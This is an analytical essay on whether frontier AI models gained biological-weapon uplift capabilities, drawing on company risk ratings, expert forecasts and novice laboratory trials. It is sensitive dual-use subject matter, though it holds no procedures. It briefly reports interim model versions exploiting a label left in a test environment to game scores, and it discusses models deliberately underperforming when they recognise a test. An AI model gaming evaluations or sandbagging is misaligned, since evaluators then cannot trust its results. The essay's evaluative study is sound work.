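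The date of the decision is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it also reflects when Anthropic was ready. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them, because it wanted practice in running the safeguards. If it had made that decision one model earlier or later, the date would have been different even with no difference in what the models could do.

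The threshold is also lower than the capability Amodei predicted. Anthropic's May 2025 report words the threshold in two ways. One requires the model to significantly help people with basic scientific training in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, and the other requires it to help them create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it. Under the first wording, help with a single stage might be enough. Amodei had told the Senate that models might fill in *all* the missing pieces. An attacker who gets excellent help with most stages but remains stuck on one still has no weapon. Every plan in the trial had critical failures, which is direct evidence that Claude Opus 4 did not fill in all the pieces for the participants.

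This does not refute the testimony, since the period Amodei named was still ahead and he had spoken only of a substantial risk. He might, for example, have meant a 30 percent chance where a sceptic would have said 3 percent. Models clearly gaining the full ability by July 2026 would then have been ten times as likely on his view as on the sceptic's. Models clearly not gaining it would have been only about 1.4 times as likely on the sceptic's view as on his (97 percent against 70). Without stating a probability, Amodei stood to gain far more credit if the ability arrived than he could lose if it did not.

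### Anthropic's judgements on later models

The testimony is better judged by the models Anthropic released within the two to three years it covered. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, 33 months after the hearing. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of its system card, lists the model as having "likely crossed" CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. The companion page *Section 2* gives results from a virology trial in which people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The trend matches the direction Amodei predicted, but 4.3 critical failures is still several more than an attacker could make and still succeed.

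In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. But it wrote, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model released the same month, could give limited help to people otherwise unable to make such weapons. On July 24, 2026, one day before the three years ended, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5, a model it again treated as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

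In September, sixteen months after Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but the judgement was still partly precautionary. It appears in the summary of the system card, and the rest of the document is less firm. Anthropic writes there that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, that earlier models were "conservatively treated" as passing it, and that the automated tests suggest the new model "may" pass it.

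Tests of Mythos 5.1 give some idea of what was missing. Biology experts who worked with the model on attack scenarios gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. None gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading specialist. Science fellows at Anthropic tried to design a dangerous agent with its help, and reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible. The model tended to be too optimistic until someone challenged it. Reviewers found guessed quantities and errors of a factor of ten or more. People who knew how to question the model caught such mistakes more often, while others carried them into their plans. This is a serious obstacle for the novices in Amodei's warning, since they are the least able to notice that an answer is wrong.

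A separate exercise suggests that models can make up for some missing expertise. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell those two teams' plans from the others, and the best team without a plant-disease specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. But all five were trained biologists, so the exercise provides little evidence about people with only a basic science education.

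Anthropic kept the same arrangement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The public version, Fable, has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had shown that the cybersecurity risks were real, and that biological risks "may soon follow". He could have meant that the capability was still incomplete, or that it existed and safeguards were holding the danger back. Either way, he still placed the danger in the future, 35 months after he told the Senate to expect it in two to three years.

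The evidence supports part of Amodei's testimony. Models became much more useful for planning a biological attack at about the time he expected, but by July 2026 nobody had shown publicly that they could fill in all the missing pieces for someone without expertise. The absence of attacks does not help settle whether he was right, because his prediction assumed there would be no guardrails of the kind Anthropic had put in place. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

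### A company judging its own warning

Anthropic's announcement that a threshold is near does not independently confirm its chief executive's warning, because after he issued it the company wrote the threshold, chose the tests and decided what the results meant. Anthropic also sells the models. A company in this position might exaggerate a danger to make its product look powerful or to win influence over regulation, or it might equally play the danger down to avoid the cost of safeguards.

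Anthropic could also change the rules. When it launched Claude Opus 4, the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of altering its own voluntary commitments. Amodei has since defended revising such policies, writing in 2026 that a company with a fixed list of requirements can put 95 percent of its compliance effort into things that turn out to matter very little, while large risks go unlisted. That is a reasonable argument for flexibility, but flexibility makes the thresholds less useful for testing old predictions, because a forecast can't be scored reliably against a threshold that the forecaster's company may change.

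Others have questioned the tests themselves. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* observes that models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge. Once nearly every new model passes a test, passing it no longer helps anyone decide whether a model is dangerous. The virology questions had reached that point by May 2025, when Anthropic called them saturated.

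Trials with people are more informative. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials*, part of a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that the CB-2 verdict relies heavily on evaluations that people carry out. But an outsider cannot easily repeat those without similar experts and a version of the model that does not refuse.

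Anthropic replies that it did not work alone. Deloitte graded the Opus 4 trial and wrote the questions about biological weapons, and the non-profit SecureBio built or helped build several of the other tests. Anthropic withholds some results because they are sensitive, but says it shares the complete assessment with its outside testers. In a post defending its focus on biology, Anthropic noted that every safety framework from a leading AI company mentions biological risk. Amodei also cited similar concerns that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had already raised with the Senate in March 2023.

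Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told senators that his biosecurity firm had been testing leading models since February 2023, including in controlled experiments. Gryphon did this work with the developers, as Deloitte did later. Outside testers make it less likely that a company has misreported a score, but they do not decide how high a score is too high. That was the decision that mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards based on a result below its own threshold.

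The pattern of verdicts is a better defence against the charge that Anthropic wanted alarming results for publicity. If it had, it would have had little reason to clear Claude Sonnet 4 in the same document, or to keep finding that its strongest models fell short of CB-2. The safeguards also have drawbacks, since they require extra computing power and block some legitimate research. None of this shows that the company set the threshold in the right place.

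The June 2026 forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposed making such judgements easier to follow by adding intermediate levels tied to the particular bottlenecks a model removes. It pointed out that Anthropic had added protections in response to CB-2 while judging that the model had not reached that threshold, so important decisions were being made in a grey area between thresholds. Intermediate levels would also have suited Amodei's prediction, which was about missing pieces that someone could have listed and counted, at least in private.

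Amodei no longer thinks companies should make the final decision on releasing their models. In his 2026 essay, he proposes that qualified third parties test powerful models for biological and other severe risks, and that the government be able to block a release.

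## OpenAI's and Google's biological risk ratings

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rate their own models for biological risk, which gives two more dated records to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it could not rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI said the same in July, and Google DeepMind said it about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model released in August. Three separate findings would support the "not yet" explanation much better than one company's opinion. But Google DeepMind later decided that its model had not reached the threshold, and OpenAI was still calling its rating a precaution in September 2026.

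### OpenAI's path to a High rating

GPT-4 had no official rating when it launched in March 2023, because OpenAI did not publish its first Preparedness Framework until that December. The model's system card relied on outside experts, who questioned GPT-4 and thought that access to it alone would not be enough for someone to acquire a biological weapon, though it could shorten the research. The framework introduced four ratings: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, Low after testing how much it helped experts and novices answer questions about creating a biological threat.

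In September 2024 OpenAI rated o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, as Medium risk. The model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI did not rate it higher because making such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace.

Five months later, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) also rated deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, as Medium, but it was much less reassuring. The tests were six sets of written questions, mostly about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI said several of these tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. Helping novices that much would meet its definition of High, and OpenAI expected models to cross that line "in the near future".

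Models still could not replace laboratory skills in February 2025, but the definition of High requires only meaningful help. This threshold, like Anthropic's, is lower than the capability that the 2023 warnings described.

OpenAI gave its first High rating on July 17, 2025, to ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the rating precautionary and says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

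The test scores do little to explain why the rating changed in July. On 350 virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, and even GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40 percent. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored highest of the models tested but still below 42 percent, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* pointed out that the agent performed much like o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not rated High.

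Outside testers saw a somewhat larger difference between the agent and o3. SecureBio, which had also built tests for Anthropic, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. A model no better than o3 would get four or more right at most about 5 percent of the time. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong and that suited a model good at searching, and the agent failed on hard virology questions, as o3 had. Seven other experts, who each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse, thought it could greatly help graduate students who had laboratory experience. They also found that it made errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

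OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been close to High, and that a series of small improvements can add up to reach the threshold. This is a sensible way to avoid passing it unnoticed, but it makes the date of the High rating somewhat arbitrary, because OpenAI could have made the same argument about o3 in April or waited for GPT-5 in August.

### Scoring the forecast of early 2025

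OpenAI's February statement was a short-range forecast, and the company repeated it in June, when Fortune (2025) reported that executives expected upcoming models to reach High soon. OpenAI announced the High rating about four weeks after that report and 142 days after the February forecast. The forecast correctly predicted what OpenAI would announce, though a company has an advantage in predicting its own announcements.

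However, OpenAI had forecast in February that models would cross the threshold, and it has never said definitely that one did. The forecast also had no probability and no end date. Suppose that "we expect" meant 80 percent. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. If the event is the High rating, OpenAI scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$, which is excellent. If the event is the capability itself, the score depends on $q$, the probability that models really had crossed the threshold:

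$$0.04q + 0.64(1-q).$$

The expected score is better than 0.25 only if $q$ is above 0.65. A reader who thinks models were equally likely to have crossed the threshold or not should expect a score of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

### Ratings after ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* treats the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High on the same basis as ChatGPT agent. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the rating to all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, so the rating no longer distinguished OpenAI's strongest models from its weaker ones.

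OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still calls the High rating precautionary and says that laboratory studies with people "may ultimately change this conclusion". Four written tests, each with a threshold based on experts' scores, informed the rating.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | If refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
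| Faults in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Know-how that people learn by doing the work | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI says that Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the test of practical know-how only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Before that adjustment, Astra's score corresponds to 38 right answers out of 60, and the refusals add 16. The adjustment is less generous than it sounds, because Astra would still have passed, with 86 percent, if it had answered the 16 questions it refused as well as it did the other 44. A bigger problem is that OpenAI suspects two of the tests Astra passed are saturated.

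The forum post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls the case for a High rating "clear", but OpenAI's more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The scores show that Astra outperforms most experts on some written troubleshooting, whereas the threshold is about what novices can do with the model's help.

Astra did not reach Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI tested this by asking Astra to predict the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses, and the model missed the threshold on all four tests. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

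A low score can also reflect a flawed test. Astra scored zero on an older test of protein binding that OpenAI was retiring, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 percent. OpenAI also found that some interim versions of the model had used a label left in the test environment to determine how many correct answers each question had.

### Google DeepMind's alert

Google DeepMind's risk ratings became less alarming as its models improved. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) says that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The company could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the Critical Capability Level, but after further analysis concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro, the next major model, did not reach the alert.

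Gemini 3 Pro improved on a set of general laboratory questions and showed no significant change on SecureBio's virology test, but the framework had changed. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures, and its assessments now put more weight on the additional harm a model might cause and less on capability in isolation. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to release a model. However, it means that the disappearance of the alert is not evidence of a fall in capability, and that the two verdicts are not directly comparable.

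The Deep Think decision is more informative because it shows that a precautionary judgement can be a false alarm. Anthropic and OpenAI might also have reversed their own judgements after more analysis.

Google DeepMind concluded that none of the evidence it considered for Gemini 3 Pro showed the uplift its threshold requires, but it kept safeguards in place. The model's answers were generally accurate, but they added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail that attackers with few resources would need. Outside testers found that the model saved trained people time but gave less trained people little help and sometimes made them do worse. The company also considered preliminary results from Panoplia Laboratories' randomised laboratory trial, which compared novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet.

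In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas of risk. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses biological and related risks against both the new and the existing thresholds. It also considers whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which the biological part of the Gemini 3 Pro report did not discuss. If a model did that, a low score would not show what it could do for an attacker.

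### Whether the judgements are independent

By the end of 2025, OpenAI was treating its best models as High and Anthropic was using its stronger safeguards, while Google DeepMind said its best model had not reached the threshold. Yet testers at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that the models saved trained people time but gave answers with errors or gaps that could cause a beginner to fail. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the companies' rules. OpenAI and Anthropic moved to the stricter category when in doubt, while Google DeepMind had to judge whether severe harm would increase.

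The evidence behind these ratings also overlaps a great deal. All three companies use SecureBio's virology questions. OpenAI developed its test of practical know-how with Gryphon Scientific, which Deloitte bought in 2024, and Deloitte then wrote Anthropic's questions about biological weapons. Some of the same people may have decided what OpenAI and Anthropic should look for.

The definitions also draw on common sources. Google cites the OpenAI and Anthropic policies in its September 2025 framework, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes emerging practices across the industry. Other developers had much less to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the tests that seven companies had reported by July 2025, and the entry for the Chinese company DeepSeek is "None".

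Competition could also push companies toward similar ratings. After Anthropic announced stronger safeguards, a rival without them might have looked careless, and a company loses fewer customers to restrictions if its competitors have them too. There is no direct evidence that this influenced OpenAI, and the timing makes it less likely, because OpenAI forecast its High rating in February 2025, three months before Anthropic's announcement.

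The amount of overlap makes a real difference to how much the three judgements of 2025 should persuade anyone. Suppose that each one, taken alone, is three times as likely if models had become substantially more useful to novices as if they had not (an invented figure). For someone who starts at even odds, three independent judgements multiply to 27 to 1, or 96 percent. If all three merely repeat the same evidence, the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75 percent. For partial overlap, a standard approximation replaces the number of judgements $n$ with an effective number

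$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $\rho = 0.5$, three judgements are worth 1.5, and the result is about 84 percent. Google DeepMind's reversal should lower that figure again.

There is still a good case that the ratings reflect a real change. Using the same tests makes the scores easier to compare. Three companies trained their models separately, and all three companies' models improved at laboratory biology. GPT-6 Astra did well even on protocols that had never been online, so it could not have looked up the answers. OpenAI also kept ChatGPT agent below High for cyber and GPT-6 Astra below High for the ability to improve AI itself, so it was not raising every rating at once.

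Outside testers have also published unflattering results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refused more than 90 percent. This result concerns safeguards rather than the model's capabilities, but it suggests that working with OpenAI did not stop SecureBio from criticising its models.

The improvement on written tests is well established. The companies also assume, with less support, that a model which does well on those tests can help a novice succeed in a laboratory. If this assumption is wrong, every company that relies on it will make the same mistake. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study at Los Alamos, explains that the assumption is doubtful because untrained people often lack skill rather than knowledge.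 The pilot tested this directly by having employees with no laboratory experience carry out a standard procedure, some with an AI model and others with only the internet.

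## Expert forecasts of biological capability and the tests that followed

The Los Alamos pilot had only ten participants, too few to show whether a model that does well on written tests can help a novice in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 the non-profit Active Site, then known as Panoplia Laboratories, ran a trial fifteen times as large. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked biologists and security specialists how soon models would gain certain abilities and how much danger would follow. Models matched leading virologists on a hard written test years before most of these specialists expected, but they helped novices in the laboratory less than a second group of specialists expected.

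### A conditional forecast with numbers

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. More than three quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of the 46 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

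The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what language models could do in early 2026. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent with no assumption about AI, and at 1.5 percent if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

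This conditional warning is much more exact than most because the participants specified the test, the harm, the year and the size of the increase. Anyone can check whether a model has met the condition, but the increase in risk is almost impossible to verify, because 2028 will very probably pass without such an epidemic whether the true risk is 0.3 or 1.5 percent.

The median expert's estimate was 1.25 percent for a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if frontier models stayed proprietary, their developers protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Judging by the medians, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. If the experts were right, a world with dangerous models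 and good safeguards would look almost the same as one whose models were not yet dangerous.

Most of the experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median participant did not expect a model to match the best team of virologists until after 2030.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The troubleshooting test in the survey was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include images. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one recent model's results on the test, the questions cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. Epoch AI explains that the virologists wanted practical questions whose answers nobody could find online, and that the questions often drew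 on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down.

According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question has between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas of expertise. The leading model of April 2025 did better than 94 percent of the virologists.

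The strict marking explains much of why the virologists scored so low on questions about their own specialism. If someone judges each of a question's $k$ statements correctly with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is $r^k$. With seven statements, a score of 22.1 percent corresponds to judging about 81 percent of the statements correctly. Someone who judged 90 percent correctly would score 48 percent, more than twice as much. A model with a fairly modest lead in knowledge can therefore have a large lead in score.

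The survey's participants forecast when a model would match the best team, a higher bar than matching the average virologist. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio tested this together and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already matched the best team. They thought models had probably also met a second condition from the survey, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

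Models reached these levels in the months after the participants answered, so the participants had not overlooked a published result. But most of them expected the ability more than five years too late. This is the opposite of the error that critics of AI warnings usually accuse experts of, which is expecting dangerous abilities too soon.

If the participants' conditional forecast was right, the risk for 2028 should now be about 1.5 percent. A later survey suggests that forecasters did not accept that figure. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that the institute began planning with Active Site in August 2025, after o3 had met the condition. The 77 forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the same as the first survey's baseline. The later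 survey's definition was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage, so if anything its estimate should have been higher.

The two surveys had different samples, and some people in the second may not have known about o3's result or may have been counting on safeguards. The condition may also have seemed less important once a model had met it. Someone who thinks no model before the 2030s could beat the best virologists will probably imagine the first one to do so with many other abilities. When a 2025 model does it, that person can reasonably conclude that the test was easier than it looked.

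### What written tests leave out

In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological evaluations. Question-and-answer tests made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Four companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) did not appear to have published any biological evaluations.

Epoch AI considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the two other tests that companies used most. One of those resembled a science quiz. The other included published laboratory protocols in which the model had to find errors added by the test's designers. An attacker would have little use for that skill, because the correct protocols are already public.

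Even on the better test, the reviewers thought a low score was more informative than a high one, because working in a laboratory is so different from answering questions about it. They described two objections that the companies' evaluations did not fully address. The first is that some laboratory skill is physical and comes only with practice. The second is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up secretly. The reviewers suspected that sceptics exaggerated the first objection, since virologists did not seem to treat physical skill as much more important than other obstacles. They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions with Claude Opus 4 because the evaluations could not rule out that possibility.

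Newer tests are closer to real laboratory work, and models do worse on them. *LABBench2* (2026), an update of one of the tests that Epoch AI had criticised, uses open-ended answers and includes tasks that require finding papers or working with files. Models' accuracy was between 26 and 46 percent lower than on the original. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar and Singhal, 2026) has 149 tasks based on changes that scientists had made to published protocols during their own experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 percent, and the other eight models scored between 34.1 and 47.1 percent. Models still give only written answers in these tests, so a gap between the tests and laboratory work remains.

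*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for assessments with proper controls and realistic conditions. Two studies published in February 2026 partly met this call. Both gave novices models of the same generation, one study for work at a computer and the other for work in a laboratory.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, compared how novices with language models and novices with only the internet did on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each typically did one longer task, either with models or without. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the hardest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and,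 from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

Overall, access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about three and a half times the original rate. The paper's abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they rise faster than accuracy does. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio was 2.63 to 6.87, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

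On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7 percent, novices with only the internet 5.1 percent, and experts 22.2 percent. On a similar test about human pathogens, the same groups scored 41.3, 10.4 and 31.0 percent. Experts scored highest on a test of molecular biology. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had at most half an hour for each question while the novices had ample time.

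The exception was a long virology problem, where novices without models did about as well as those with them (58.2 and 53.4 percent). Everyone working on it had the published paper that the problem came from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the hardest part, finding the right source. If so, models may have helped on the other tests partly by finding information quickly, which would help an attacker less once they had the right papers.

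On most of the tests, models working alone did better than novices using them. Many participants tried to check the models' answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, though deferring is a good strategy only when the model is usually right.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that about 90 percent of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They took this as evidence that safeguards hardly limit misuse. But at least one of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, excludes explicitly hazardous material, so its questions should be less likely to trigger refusals than the questions an attacker would need to ask.

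### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes Active Site's trial in full. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants who had almost no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology-related subjects, so they resembled the people in Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions. After all the participants had received four hours of training in using language models, Active Site randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone.

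Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They started with basic measuring skills and went on to three core tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use as a tool. The fifth task was measuring RNA. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials but no protocols and no instruction beyond safety training. Participants had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

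The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and the safety classifiers were off. The trial therefore tested capability with little interference from the safeguards that made some earlier results hard to interpret.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
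| Same task, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all the data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome, and the models made no detectable difference to it. The cell-growing result for regular attenders is statistically significant only without correction for multiple comparisons.

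The estimate in the last row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues chose after seeing how few people had finished. The model pools all five tasks and gives a 95 percent probability that the true ratio for a typical task lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85 percent. If the ratio follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale that matches the published range, the probability that AI models more than double a novice's success is about 13 percent. So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but moderate uplift remains quite possible.

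The group with models also showed signs of progress that the main outcome did not measure. The team divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the group with models. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn such progress into success, though the trial cannot show how often.

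Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to models came to think them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Of those with access, 40 percent never showed a model an image, although beginners need help with things like photographs of struggling cells.

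Parry and colleagues had asked the 77 forecasters of their survey to predict the main result before it was known.

| Median prediction for finishing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, overestimated the novices the most. The sample included only 17 virologists, so their ranking below the other groups may be partly luck. But the forecasters as a whole expected models to more than double the success rate, and a reader of the computer study might make the same mistake. On written problems, the models of mid-2025 more than tripled novices' accuracy. In Anthropic's trial of written attack plans, Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of about 2.5. At the laboratory bench, the best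 estimate was that models raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4.

The trial result lowered the forecasters' concern only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second time, 26 reduced their estimate of the risk for 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change was reasonable because the trial had ruled out only large effects, and because the risk also depends on people with more training than the novices in the trial.

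### Whether hands-on skill is the obstacle

The laboratory trial supports the "not yet" explanation for the warnings of 2022 to 2024. If the best models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, did not greatly help novices over eight weeks, then GPT-4 is unlikely to have done so in 2023. But the explanation also includes the claim that better models will provide the missing capabilities, and some people see the trial as evidence for that claim while others see it as evidence against it.

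Sceptics can argue that the obstacle is a lack of physical skill, which no amount of text provides. The participants' preference for YouTube fits this view, since watching someone work sterilely teaches something that a written description may not. The trial also did not require them to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into a complete project, as an attacker would have to. If these are the real obstacles, models could keep improving for years with little effect on the danger, and "not yet" would be the wrong explanation for the quiet years.

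The opposing reading is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to review the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose which of the supplied pieces to use and how to join them, a step they could do entirely at a computer.

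According to the original count, 56 of the 60 people with AI models who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. By the new count, 31 of the 60 used either the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their last attempt. The 12 who finished were therefore 41 percent of the 29 who could have succeeded, compared with 21 percent of the 56.

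More people failed at the computer than at the bench, which is strong evidence that hands-on skill was not the only problem. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Another 17 people made the right choices and still failed, so a substantial obstacle would have remained even with better advice.

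Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes described in their study, and that older models handled badly written prompts much worse, which matters for novices because they often do not know what to ask. SecureBio has some stake in the conclusion because it developed a written test whose importance depends on knowledge being a real bottleneck. But the notebooks record which pieces people used, and that part of the finding does not depend on anyone's view of tacit knowledge.

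SecureBio's staff have also challenged the idea that laboratory skill is a single barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no document describes. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow human cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult, but very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

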